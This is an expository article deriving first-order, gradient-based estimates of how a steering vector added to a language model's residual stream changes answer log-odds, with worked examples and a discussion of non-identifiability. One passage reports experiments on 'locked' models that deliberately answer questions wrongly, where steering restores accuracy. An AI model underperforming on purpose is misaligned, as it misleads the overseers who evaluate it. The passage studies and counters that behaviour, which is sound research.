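# Predicting the effect of a steering vector from gradients: the first-order approximation and its limits

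## Adding a vector to the residual stream and measuring the result

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations while it runs, without changing its weights or prompt. Researchers have used it to make models refuse more or less often, flatter the user, and turn conversations towards weddings. They must choose a vector, a place to add it and a strength, and they usually learn the effect by running the steered model. For small edits, they can instead estimate the effect in advance with a first-order approximation, which uses a gradient from the unsteered model.

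### The residual stream, from token to probability

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model turns each token into a long vector of numbers, and each layer then computes an update and adds it to that vector. The running sum at one token position is that position's residual stream, and its value at a given layer is the activation, h. Later papers credit this view of the architecture to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per position.

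Each layer has two parts. Attention computes its update for a position from the residual streams of that position and all earlier ones. The feed-forward network works on one position at a time. In the usual modern arrangement, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out in detail, both parts take a normalised copy of the stream as input and add their output to the original:

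h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h), with the normalised streams of earlier positions)

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(Norm(h′))

Attention never draws on later positions, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt. The model predicts the next token from that position.

In the Llama models, Norm is RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper substitute for the older LayerNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root-mean-square size:

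RMSNorm(h) = γ ⊙ h / rms(h), with rms(h) = √((h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²) / d)

Here d is the number of coordinates, γ is a vector of learned gains, and ⊙ is coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. (Implementations also add a tiny constant under the root to prevent division by zero.) The division discards the length of h and keeps its direction. With two coordinates and gains of 1, the activations (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.85, 1.13). Adding the same steering vector therefore has less effect on a longer activation. Adding (1, 0) to (3, 4) raises the first normalised coordinate from 0.85 to 1.00, but adding it to (30, 40) raises that coordinate by less than 0.02.

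After the last layer the model normalises once more and multiplies the result by the output matrix, also known as the unembedding matrix, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. The product is a list of scores, one per token. These are the logits. Write z(a) for the logit of token a. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

p(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(t)), where the sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary.

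### What the edit changes

Steering replaces the activation at one layer by

h → h + αv

where v is the steering vector and the number α is the steering strength. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the edit in just this form. The vector is the same for every prompt, while h is not. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, point out that the edit amounts to giving the layer an extra bias term, a constant that it adds to its output whatever the input.

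Everything the model computed before the edited place stays as it was. Everything after it has to be computed again. Suppose that someone edits the last position and that m layers remain. Let u₁, …, uₘ be the updates those layers add in the ordinary run and u₁′, …, uₘ′ the updates they add in the steered run. The final activation then changes by

αv + (u₁′ − u₁) + … + (uₘ′ − uₘ)

The first term is the added vector itself, which the running sum carries to the end. The remaining terms are the resulting changes in the later layers' outputs. They have no simple formula, because attention may shift to other tokens and inactive feed-forward units may become active. These changes can reinforce the added vector or counteract it. If the edit is made after the last layer, only the final normalisation can still respond to it, so one can nearly work out the effect by hand. An edit at an earlier token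 position affects the prediction only if attention carries it to the last position.

### Where steering vectors come from

The current practice goes back to *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), which named the method activation addition. Others had already searched for steering vectors by gradient descent, but Turner and colleagues showed that subtracting activations could be enough. They run the model on two short prompts, "Love" and "Hate", record the activations at a chosen layer, and subtract the second set from the first to get the steering vector. They then multiply the vector by a coefficient, usually below 15, and add it to the input of the same layer while the model processes a new prompt. With this vector added, the model completed "I hate you because" with a declaration of love instead of an insult.

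A steering vector computed from a single pair of prompts is noisy. "Love" and "Hate" differ in sentiment, but also in spelling and in the phrases they tend to occur in, and subtracting their activations keeps all of these differences. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023; often cited under the first author's earlier name, Rimsky) objected in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* that activation addition did not work consistently across behaviours or prompts. They instead averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs.

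One of their pairs, for the behaviour of corrigibility (a model's willingness to let people change it), begins with a question. The developers would like the model to use more slang and less formal language: does it consent? Answer A is yes and answer B is no. The positive prompt is the question followed by the letter A, and the negative prompt is the same question followed by B. Panickssery and colleagues record the activation at the answer letter in both prompts, subtract, and repeat this for every question in the set. For n questions the vector is

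v = (1/n) Σ [h(question, positive answer) − h(question, negative answer)]

which equals the mean activation over the positive prompts minus the mean over the negative ones. Hence the name difference-in-means vector. The wording of each question is common to both prompts, so most of its influence drops out of the difference. The contrast between the letters A and B does not drop out of any one pair, but it averages away over the set if the corrigible answer is A about as often as B. Panickssery and colleagues then add the vector at every token position after the user's prompt, whereas Turner and colleagues add theirs at selected positions only. Both groups keep the strength moderate, and Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers spoiled the text.

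### The logit margin and the log-odds

To measure what an edit has done, one needs a number. A convenient choice compares two candidate next tokens a and b, such as the letters A and B in the question above. The logit margin is

M = z(a) − z(b)

It has a direct meaning in terms of probability. Dividing p(a) by p(b) puts the same softmax sum under both, and the sum cancels:

p(a) / p(b) = exp(z(a)) / exp(z(b)) = exp(z(a) − z(b))

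Taking logarithms gives log(p(a)/p(b)) = z(a) − z(b) = M. The margin M is therefore the log-odds of a against b, and it does not depend on the logits of other tokens.

If a vocabulary has three tokens, "Yes", "No" and "Maybe", with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the logit margin of "Yes" over "No" is 1. If the logit of "Maybe" rises to 3, the probability of "Yes" falls to 0.24 and that of "No" to 0.09, but the margin is still 1. The margin depends only on the logits of "Yes" and "No", so changes to other logits don't affect it, but it also doesn't show when a third answer becomes more likely than both.

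Answers of more than one token need a slightly wider definition. For the prompt "Write a short review for this restaurant", Xu and colleagues compare a review that praises the food and service with one that complains about them. They define the preference log-odds as the log-probability of the first text minus that of the second. This equals M when each answer is a single token, but for longer answers it does not reduce to one difference of logits, because after the two texts diverge, the model predicts their tokens from different contexts, with different softmax sums.

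Probability is a less suitable scale because the same change in log-odds changes it by different amounts, depending on its starting value. The table shows the effect of adding one unit of log-odds when the probabilities of a and b sum to 1.

| Probability of a before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Probability of a after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −2.94 | −1.94 | 0.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
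| 0.95 | 2.94 | 3.94 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 5.60 | 0.996 |

The same push raises the probability of *a* by 23 percentage points if it starts at 50 per cent, but by only 3 points if it starts at 95 per cent. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a wider range for two added units, which can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or 40, depending on the baseline. They base their case for log-odds on the architecture. The residual stream is a sum, and apart from the final normalisation, M is the dot product of that sum with a fixed direction, the output matrix's column for *a* minus its column for *b*. A component that always writes the same vector into the stream therefore adds about the same amount to M on every prompt, while its effect on the probability depends on everything else in the sum.

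They also warn that M can rise either because a has become more likely or because b has become less likely. If the model strongly favoured b before the edit, an edit that merely damages the model and flattens its predictions will also raise M, so the two log-probabilities are worth checking separately.

### Slopes, gradients and patching

A tangent line approximates a curve near one point with a straight line that touches the curve there and has the same slope. For example, the curve that converts log-odds M into probability has a value of 0.5 and a slope of 0.25 at M = 0, so the tangent line predicts a probability of 0.75 at M = 1. The true value is 0.73. At M = 4 the line predicts 1.5, which is not a valid probability, while the true value is 0.98. A slope measured at one point gives good predictions for short steps, but we can't tell from that slope alone how short the steps must be.

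A gradient is the same idea for a function with many inputs. The preference log-odds depend on every coordinate of h, and each coordinate has its own slope, the rate at which the log-odds change when that coordinate moves a little and the others stay fixed. The list of these slopes is the activation gradient, g. One backward pass, the procedure also used to compute gradients in training, gives g at every layer and token position of a given prompt. Multiplying each coordinate of αv by its slope and adding the products gives the predicted change in the log-odds, α g·v.

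This use of gradients became familiar through a related experiment, activation patching, in which the researcher replaces an activation from one run with the corresponding activation from another. Heimersheim and Nanda describe it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites a chosen activation with the stored one, and measures how far the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" move. If they move far, that activation carried information about which landmark the prompt named. *For What Reason?* (2026), which studies how models handle cause and contrast, follows the same pattern and compares the logits of "able" and "unable".

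Overwriting h with a stored activation is the same as adding the stored activation minus h, at strength 1. A patch to the residual stream is therefore a steering edit whose vector is specific to one pair of prompts. Like any other steering edit, each patch needs a separate forward pass to test. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating the results from a gradient instead.

Testing steering vectors directly can take many runs. To find the best layer, Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of their models at strengths of −1 and +1 on 50 test questions. This required 3,200 steered runs per behaviour in the smaller, 32-layer model, and they studied seven behaviours. The results were hard to predict. At layer 13 of the larger model, a strength of +1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, but a sycophancy vector built by the same method and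 added at the same layer and strength lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60. A backward pass on the unsteered model takes little compute by comparison, and the resulting gradients can be used to estimate the effect of any vector at any strength without running the steered model.

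## The first-order formula for the change in log-odds

The first-order estimate is simply the linear term of a Taylor expansion, but finding the gradient g takes more work. We can derive g by hand after the last layer, then apply the chain rule backward one layer at a time to find it for earlier layers.

### From Taylor's theorem to a dot product

For a fixed prompt, layer and token position, if the other activations at that layer keep their values from the unsteered run, the rest of the forward pass is a function from the activation h at that position to the logits. *Activation Flow* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) calls this function the logit map and applies it to multiple-choice questions, where it has one output for each answer letter. The difference between two of these outputs is the logit margin, M(h).

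Steering moves the activation along a straight line from h to h + αv. Both h and v stay the same as α varies, so the margin along this line is a function of one number:

f(α) = M(h + αv)

If f is smooth, Taylor's theorem gives

f(α) = f(0) + α f′(0) + ½ α² f″(c)

for some c between 0 and α. The chain rule supplies f′(0). When α grows by a tiny amount, coordinate i of the activation moves vᵢ times as far, and the margin responds at the rate ∂M/∂hᵢ. Adding up the d coordinates,

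f′(0) = (∂M/∂h₁) v₁ + … + (∂M/∂h_d) v_d = g·v

Leaving out the last Taylor term gives the first-order formula:

M(h + αv) ≈ M(h) + α g·v

The error is second order in α, so halving a small α cuts it to about a quarter. The formula depends only on the product αv, because doubling the length of v and halving α gives the same edit.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the approximation for all the logits at once. They use the Jacobian instead of g, which is a matrix of the slope of each output with respect to each input, with one row per output. The gradient of the margin is the Jacobian's row for token a minus its row for token b.

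Attribution patching uses the same formula, with the difference between two stored activations in place of αv. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examines whether transformers are smooth enough for it. Softmax is smooth, as are GeLU and SiLU, two common feed-forward activation functions. Normalisation is smooth except at degenerate inputs, which for RMSNorm means an activation of zero. The older activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a kink where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that a feed-forward ReLU network is exactly linear between kinks, so the formula is exact until an edit pushes some unit across its kink. A whole transformer is never linear in this way, because attention and normalisation are curved.

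### One forward pass and one backward pass

The estimate takes three steps. The first is to run the model on the prompt without steering, keep the activations, and record M(h). The second is to run a backward pass from M, which gives the gradient at every layer and position. The third is to take the dot product of v with the gradient at the chosen layer and position, multiply it by α, and add the result to M(h).

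The first two steps do not involve v, so the gradient at a given layer and position can be reused for every candidate vector there. Each further candidate takes only one dot product, which is 4,096 multiplications in a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. Scoring a thousand candidates therefore takes about four million multiplications, whereas a model with eight billion parameters performs roughly eight billion for every token it processes. Testing a vector at another layer or position also takes just one dot product, because the same backward pass has already computed the gradient there. A new prompt or a new pair of answers requires another backward pass.

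The formula would estimate the results of all 3,200 steered runs in Panickssery and colleagues' search for the best layer from 50 forward and 50 backward passes, one pair for each test question. Checking an estimate still takes a steered run. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes computing the logit margin once with steering and once without. α g·v estimates the difference between these two margins.

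A Jacobian–vector product carries the derivative forwards, from v at the edited place to the output, and gives the first-order change in every logit in the vocabulary for that one vector. Backpropagation starts from one output quantity and gives its slope for all vectors. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) uses both, because the full Jacobian, with a row for every token, would be inefficient to construct. The forward product is suited to finding which tokens a single vector favours, while the gradient is suited to searching through many vectors for a fixed pair of answers.

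*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a method that computes the whole Jacobian from an intermediate layer to the final residual stream, which takes d backward passes per prompt. With 4,096 coordinates, that is 4,096 backward passes, compared with one for a single margin.

### The gradient at the output

Suppose first that a model has no final normalisation and that someone edits the residual stream after the last layer. Let w be the output matrix's column for token a minus its column for token b. Then M(h) = w·h, and

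M(h + αv) = w·h + α w·v

The gradient is w on every prompt, and the formula is exact for every α. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove their main theorems about steering strength in a simplified model of this kind, where the steered logits are the output matrix times h + αv. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, derive the same identity for the log-probabilities of a preferred and a dispreferred token. In a transformer, the identity holds for the vector that enters the output matrix, which is the activation after the final normalisation, but steering acts before that normalisation.

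With RMSNorm and gains of 1, the root-mean-square size of h is |h|/√d, where |h| is the ordinary length. The margin becomes

M(h) = √d (w·h) / |h|

A small change in h now alters this quotient in two ways. It changes w·h in the numerator, which contributes √d w/|h| to the gradient. It also changes the length in the denominator. The gradient of |h| is ĥ = h/|h|, the unit vector along h, so the gradient of 1/|h| is −ĥ/|h|², and the contribution is −√d (w·h) ĥ/|h|². Since w·h = |h| (w·ĥ), the two add up to

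g = (√d/|h|) (w − (w·ĥ) ĥ)

The expression in the second bracket is w with its component along h removed. The remainder is perpendicular to h, so g·h = 0 and a push along h has no effect, as expected, since RMSNorm discards the length of its input. The factor √d/|h| makes the slope smaller for longer activations, so a given vector changes the log-odds less at h = (30, 40) than at h = (3, 4).

*Chaos in reason* (2026) gives the same result in matrix form. The Jacobian of RMSNorm is (√d/|h|)(I − ĥĥᵀ), where I is the identity matrix and ĥĥᵀ picks out the component along h. Multiplying it by w gives g. LayerNorm has the same structure after it subtracts the mean of the coordinates, so a push that raises every coordinate equally has no effect either.

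Learned gains change the derivation little. The gain γᵢ multiplies coordinate i after the division, so γ ⊙ w replaces w throughout. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) derives the Jacobian with gains, using a convention that omits the factor √d.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Let h = (3, 4), w = (2, −2) and v = (1, 0), and suppose the model uses RMSNorm with gains of 1. The length of h is 5, so ĥ = (0.6, 0.8) and √d/|h| = √2/5 ≈ 0.283.

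The unsteered margin is 0.283 × (2×3 − 2×4) = −0.566, so the model slightly prefers token b. For the gradient, w·ĥ = 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4. Removing the component along h gives (2, −2) + 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.24, −1.68), and multiplying by 0.283 gives

g = (0.634, −0.475)

The slope g·v is 0.634, and the predicted margin is −0.566 + 0.634α. The exact margin at strength α is the dot product of w with (3 + α, 4) after normalisation.

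| α | Steered activation | Predicted margin | Exact margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 4) | −0.566 | −0.566 |
| 0.1 | (3.1, 4) | −0.502 | −0.503 |
| 1 | (4, 4) | 0.068 | 0 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| 5 | (8, 4) | 2.60 | 1.26 |
| 10 | (13, 4) | 5.77 | 1.87 |

The error is about 0.0007 at α = 0.1 and 0.068 at α = 1. It grows roughly a hundredfold for a tenfold increase in strength, as expected of a second-order error. The predicted margin is about twice the exact one at α = 5 and three times the exact one at α = 10. The exact margin never exceeds 2.83 because, as α grows, the steered activation turns towards (1, 0) and its normalised form approaches (1.41, 0).

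The vector v = (1, 0) is the sum of a part along h, (0.36, 0.48), and a part perpendicular to it, (0.64, −0.48). Only the perpendicular part contributes to the slope, which is 0.634 × 0.64 + 0.475 × 0.48 = 0.634.

Treating the length of h as constant simplifies the calculation. The gradient becomes 0.283w = (0.566, −0.566), and the slope drops from 0.634 to 0.566. The difference of 0.068 comes from the change in length, since adding v makes h longer, which raises the existing margin of −0.566 towards zero. The simplified estimate is nevertheless exact at α = 1, where the two tokens tie, because after the last layer the normalisation only rescales w·(h + αv) by a positive factor, so the margin changes sign where that quantity does. The full gradient gives the correct slope at α = 0 and is more accurate for small edits.

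### Carrying the gradient back through the layers

Consider an edit at the last token position of an earlier layer, with m layers still to run. A layer adds an update u(h) to its input, so if A is the Jacobian of u, a small change δ in the input produces a change of δ + Aδ in the output, where Aδ is the layer's response. Across several layers these factors multiply. Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, uses this product to study stacks of feed-forward blocks:

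change in final activation ≈ (I + A_m) … (I + A₂)(I + A₁) δ

In a transformer, each A must also account for attention, where the edited stream supplies the query, one of the keys and one of the values.

The change in the margin is the dot product of this vector with the gradient at the output, g_out. Transposing a matrix moves it from one side of a dot product to the other, so one can apply the layers to g_out instead of to δ:

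g = (I + A₁)ᵀ (I + A₂)ᵀ … (I + A_m)ᵀ g_out

*CoRect* (2026) gives the same expression for the logit of a single token. The logit's gradient at a layer is the transposed Jacobian of the later layers times the token's output vector. A backward pass computes the product from right to left, starting with the vector g_out. Each step produces another vector, so the pass never needs to build the matrices.

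The two-dimensional example can take one such layer. Suppose that the layer has a single ReLU unit, which adds half of the first coordinate to the second whenever the first is positive. (A real layer would normalise its input first.) If the activation before the layer is (3, 2.5), the layer adds (0, 1.5), and the result is (3, 4) as before. An increase of 1 in the first coordinate now causes an increase of 0.5 in the second, so the transposed Jacobian adds 0.5 × (−0.475) = −0.238 to the first coordinate of the gradient:

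g before the layer = (0.634 − 0.238, −0.475) = (0.396, −0.475)

The same vector v = (1, 0) has a slope of 0.396 when added before the layer and 0.634 when added after it. When v is added before the layer, the layer raises the coordinate that favours token b, which cancels over a third of the effect. At α = 1, the formula predicts a margin of −0.170 for the edit before the layer, and the exact value is −0.235.

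In general, multiplying out the brackets in the formula for g separates these contributions. The first term, g_out, accounts for the vector that the residual stream carries unchanged to the end. Terms with one Aᵀ account for a single layer's response to the edit, terms with two account for one layer's response to another's response, and so on. Everett makes the same expansion and finds that paths through few blocks account for most of the Jacobian's magnitude in a 48-block feed-forward network with random weights. Training could change that, so the result does not justify dropping the longer paths in a language model.

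The logit lens applies the output matrix to an intermediate activation as if that activation were final. This drops all the paths through later layers, which amounts to replacing the Jacobian with the identity matrix. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* cites evidence that the logit lens is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models. The gradient formula does not need to treat the activation as final, because the backward pass includes all the paths.

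### Several edits at once

Most steering edits more than one position. Taimeskhanov and colleagues, for instance, copy the same vector to every position of the prompt. The margin is then a function of several activations, and Taylor's theorem for several inputs adds up their contributions. If the edits are δ₁, …, δₙ and the gradients at their places are g₁, …, gₙ, then

change in M ≈ g₁·δ₁ + g₂·δ₂ + … + gₙ·δₙ

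When every δ equals αv, this simplifies to α (g₁ + … + gₙ)·v, so one can sum the gradients once and reuse the result for every candidate vector. The gradient at an early position measures how much a small change there shifts the margin at the last position through attention. After the last layer, no attention remains, so the gradients are zero at every position except the last.

The same rule applies to edits at several layers, and *CoRect* states it for a set of intermediate layers. The formula sums the layers' terms, with all gradients taken from the same unsteered run. The sum counts no effect twice, because the gradient at the earlier layer already includes the first edit's downstream effects and the later layer's term covers only the vector added there. It would count effects twice if a researcher overwrote both activations with stored ones and treated each full difference as a separate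 edit, because the stored activation at the later layer already contains the consequences of the earlier difference.

The sum leaves out the interaction between edits. In the example, adding v before the ReLU layer at strength 1 raises the margin by 0.331, and adding it after the layer raises it by 0.566. Doing both raises the margin by 0.776, which is 0.121 less than the sum of the separate effects. At strength 0.1 the shortfall is 0.0016. Interactions are second order, and Zhang and Wang identify them with the off-diagonal blocks of the matrix of second derivatives, which has a block for every pair of edited places.

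When two different vectors are added at the same place, the formula predicts a change of g·(α₁v₁ + α₂v₂), so their predicted effects add. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, use this kind of linearity to combine behaviours. They take several fine-tuned weight updates, one for each behaviour, and give each a strength. They then differentiate a layer's activation with respect to each strength at zero and average the result over a dataset. Each average is a steering vector, and adding the vectors approximates the activation of a model with all the weight updates. They report that this controls both single and combined behaviours better than existing steering methods. Their formula predicts activations, and taking the dot product of its output with g would give a prediction about log-odds.

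### Answers of several tokens

For longer answers the quantity of interest is the preference log-odds of one text, A, over another, B. A model assigns a text its probability one token at a time, so each log-probability is a sum:

log p(A) = log p(a₁ | prompt) + log p(a₂ | prompt, a₁) + log p(a₃ | prompt, a₁, a₂) + …

The gradient of an answer's total log-probability is the sum of the gradients of its tokens' log-probabilities. In practice, one appends each answer to the prompt, runs the model on both texts, and backpropagates from each answer's total log-probability. This technique, called teacher forcing, keeps the answer's tokens fixed regardless of what the model would have generated. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* uses it to compute derivatives for later output tokens.

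A single log-probability has a less simple gradient than a margin, because the softmax denominator depends on every logit. Differentiating log p(a) = z(a) − log Σ exp(z(t)) gives

slope of log p(a) = slope of z(a) − average slope of all the logits

where the average gives each token a weight equal to its probability. Take the vocabulary of "Yes", "No" and "Maybe" with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and suppose that an edit raises their logits at rates of 1, 0 and 0.5 per unit of strength. The average rate is 0.71. The log-probability of "Yes" therefore rises at a rate of 0.29, and that of "No" falls at a rate of 0.71. Their difference changes at a rate of 1, which is the slope of the logit margin. The average has cancelled.

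The average cancels because both tokens follow the same context. For longer answers, Jafari and colleagues note that the gap is a difference of two logits only at the position where the texts first diverge. Earlier tokens are identical in both texts and contribute nothing. After that position, the two averages don't cancel because the contexts differ.

An edit also changes the probabilities that serve as weights. This adds some curvature, because the average slope then changes with α even where every logit is exactly linear in α. To second order, the effect depends on the covariance of the tokens' output vectors, a matrix that *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) derives from the softmax.

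Where the edit covers only the prompt, the two runs share the same activations at the edited positions, because attention never draws on later tokens. One can subtract the two gradients there and use the result as g. If the edit also covers the answer, as in the method of Panickssery and colleagues, the activations at the answer positions differ between the runs. The predicted change is then

α v·(sum of gradients over the edited positions in run A − sum of gradients over the edited positions in run B)

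where each gradient belongs to the log-probability of that run's own answer. Two forward and two backward passes supply all of them, and the result again serves for every candidate vector.

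## The gradient and the steering vector are different directions

A difference-in-means vector v is the difference between a model's mean activations on two sets of prompts. The activation gradient g measures how the preference log-odds change as the activation changes. These two directions can differ. If the prompts that show a behaviour also happen to be longer than the others, the mean activations will differ in the coordinates that track length, even if the answer doesn't depend on them. Conversely, a coordinate that strongly affects the answer may hardly differ between the two sets, so it is large in g and small in v.

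The slope combines the two directions:

g·v = |g| |v| cos θ

where θ is the angle between them. In thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The cosine between a given vector and a random one in 4,096 dimensions is typically around 1/√4096, or 0.016. A steering vector can therefore be almost perpendicular to the gradient and still have a large slope, provided that it is long.

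Suppose |g| = 0.5, |v| = 20 and cos θ = 0.05, an angle of 87 degrees. The slope is 0.5 × 20 × 0.05 = 0.5, the same as for a vector of length 1 that points straight along g. This is because v has a component of length 1 along g and one of length 19.97 perpendicular to it. The perpendicular component does not change this margin to first order, but it can change other outputs, and at larger strengths it can change this margin too.

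### Many vectors have the same slope

For one prompt and one margin, the first-order formula predicts the same effect for every vector with the same g·v. If u is perpendicular to g, then

g·(v + u) = g·v + 0 = g·v

The vectors perpendicular to g form a space of d − 1 dimensions, or 4,095 dimensions for a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. This space is the null space of the slope, the set of vectors v for which g · v is zero.

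In the earlier two-dimensional example, with h = (3, 4) and g = (0.634, −0.475), h is the only direction we can add to a steering vector without changing the slope. The vector (0.64, −0.48), which lies along g, has a slope of 0.634, and so does every vector made by adding a multiple of h to it. The formula predicts a margin of −0.502 at α = 0.1 and 0.068 at α = 1 for all of them.

| Vector | Length | Exact margin at α = 0.1 | Exact margin at α = 1 |
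|---|---|---|---|
| (0.64, −0.48) | 0.80 | −0.502 | 0.067 |
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | −0.503 | 0 |
| (4, 4) | 5.66 | −0.509 | −0.266 |

At α = 0.1 the three vectors have nearly the same effect. At α = 1 the shortest one puts token a slightly ahead, (1, 0) produces a tie, and (4, 4) puts token b ahead.

### Several prompts at once

More prompts narrow the choice of vector. With k prompts there are k gradients, and asking for a particular change cᵢ on each prompt gives k linear equations:

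g₁·v = c₁, g₂·v = c₂, …, g_k·v = c_k

If the gradients are linearly independent, these equations have solutions, and any two solutions differ by a vector perpendicular to all k gradients. The solution set therefore has d − k dimensions, or 4,056 for 40 prompts when d = 4,096.

Tan and colleagues work this out for multiple-choice questions and prescribe the logits of all q answer letters instead of one margin. They stack the Jacobians of k questions into one matrix J with qk rows. The steering vector v must then satisfy Jv = c, where c contains the required logit changes. Forty questions with four letters each give 160 equations. Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 coordinates in its residual stream, so 3,424 directions remain free.

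A further rule must select one solution. The shortest is v = J⁺c, where J⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of J. It is a combination of the rows of J, so it has no component in the null space. With a single margin it reduces to (c/|g|²) g, a step along the gradient. Tan and colleagues also try a truncated rule based on the singular value decomposition, which pairs directions in the residual stream with directions in logit space. Moving one unit along the a-th residual direction changes the logits by σₐ along the paired logit direction. Where σₐ is small, the shortest solution needs a large step to produce the required change. The truncated rule drops those directions and therefore misses the targets somewhat.

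After the last layer, the equations usually have no exact solution. The gradient of each letter's logit there is a combination of that letter's output vector and the activation h, by the RMSNorm formula derived earlier. All the gradients are therefore combinations of q output vectors and k activations, so the rank of J is at most q + k. For 40 questions with four letters each, the rank is at most 44, but reaching arbitrary targets requires a rank of 160.

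The free directions matter in practice. Tan and colleagues studied six locked models, which answer questions wrongly because of a prompt or a fine-tuned adapter. They built one vector from a few correct labels by taking many small first-order steps, recalculating J after each. Their second vector was the difference between the model's mean activations when locked and when answering honestly. They applied each vector by setting the activation's coordinate along it to a target value, which differs slightly from adding a fixed vector. With 40 labelled questions, the two vectors restored similar accuracy at the same layer on three of the six models. Yet over all their comparisons, the median absolute cosine between the two vectors was 0.05, against 0.01 for a random direction.

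That median also includes a model on which the difference-in-means direction failed, so not every comparison is between two successful edits. But sampling noise doesn't explain the low cosine, because directions computed from separate sets of 40 questions had cosines with each other of 0.71 to 0.92 under the truncated rule and at least 0.95 for difference in means.

### Identifying a steering vector from behaviour

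If many vectors have the same effect, a successful steering experiment can't show which one is the model's representation of honesty or politeness. Venkatesh and Kurapath formalize this by calling a steering vector identifiable if no other vector, apart from its own multiples, produces the same outputs on all prompts and at all strengths. They prove in Proposition 1 that steering vectors are not identifiable under the first-order approximation. They take a nonzero vector v₀ with Jv₀ = 0, where J is now the Jacobian of every logit in the vocabulary. Then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same effect on every logit.

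The proof needs such a v₀ to exist. Counting equations can't establish this, because J has a row for every token and so has far more rows than columns. Venkatesh and Kurapath instead cite evidence that the effective rank of such Jacobians is often below d. In a model with RMSNorm, one null direction does exist on each prompt, because the final normalisation discards the length of its input (ignoring the tiny constant under the root). But J and its null space differ from prompt to prompt, and v and v + v₀ agree on every prompt only if v₀ lies in all of these null spaces, which is a much stronger condition. The case for non-identifiability is stronger when an experimenter measures only a margin or a few logits on a limited set of prompts, because having fewer equations than unknowns guarantees free directions.

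Their experiments test a looser claim than the proposition. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, they built difference-in-means vectors for five traits from 50 prompt pairs each, added random unit vectors perpendicular to v, and scored the generated text with classifiers. With ten random vectors per trait, the average effect size (the difference in mean score divided by the standard deviation) was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen, below their 0.2 threshold for a negligible effect. In a further test with 50 random vectors per trait, the average exceeded 0.2 in three of the ten combinations of trait and model.

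A vector perpendicular to the steering vector v need not be perpendicular to the gradient g, so choosing these random vectors perpendicular to v doesn't guarantee that they lie in the null space. In high dimensions, a random unit vector has only a small component along any given gradient, and if v is long, adding the random vector barely changes v's direction. We would therefore expect small effects even if the model had no null space.

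Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared the difference-in-means vectors with first principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, and the effect size between them was only 0.19. This fits their claim, but the effect size would also be small if neither vector had much influence on the sentiment score.

### Using the gradient as the steering vector

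Since the gradient determines the slope, one can steer with the gradient itself. Among vectors of length 1, the slope |g| cos θ is largest when θ = 0, so the best choice is g/|g|, with a slope of |g|. For several prompts the average slope is

(1/k)(g₁·v + … + g_k·v) = ḡ·v

where ḡ is the mean gradient, and the best unit vector is ḡ/|ḡ|. Averaging can cancel much of what the individual gradients contain. If two prompts have gradients (1, 3) and (1, −3), each could have a slope of 3.16 with its own best vector, but their mean gradient is (1, 0), and the best shared vector has a slope of only 1 on each.

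"Best" here means the largest effect per unit of length, and length depends on the coordinates used for the activations. Suppose g = (1, 1), and we multiply the first coordinate by 10 and adjust the later weights to compensate. The model still computes the same outputs, but the gradient becomes (0.1, 1). A step along it in the new coordinates is a step along (0.01, 1) in the old ones, so the direction of steepest increase is now very different from (1, 1). Steering vectors don't have this problem, because their first coordinate is multiplied by 10 along with the activation's, which also leaves the slope g·v unchanged.

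Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, therefore measure the size of an edit by how much it changes the model's predictions. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, to compare the next-token probabilities before and after the edit. For a small edit δ it is approximately

KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ

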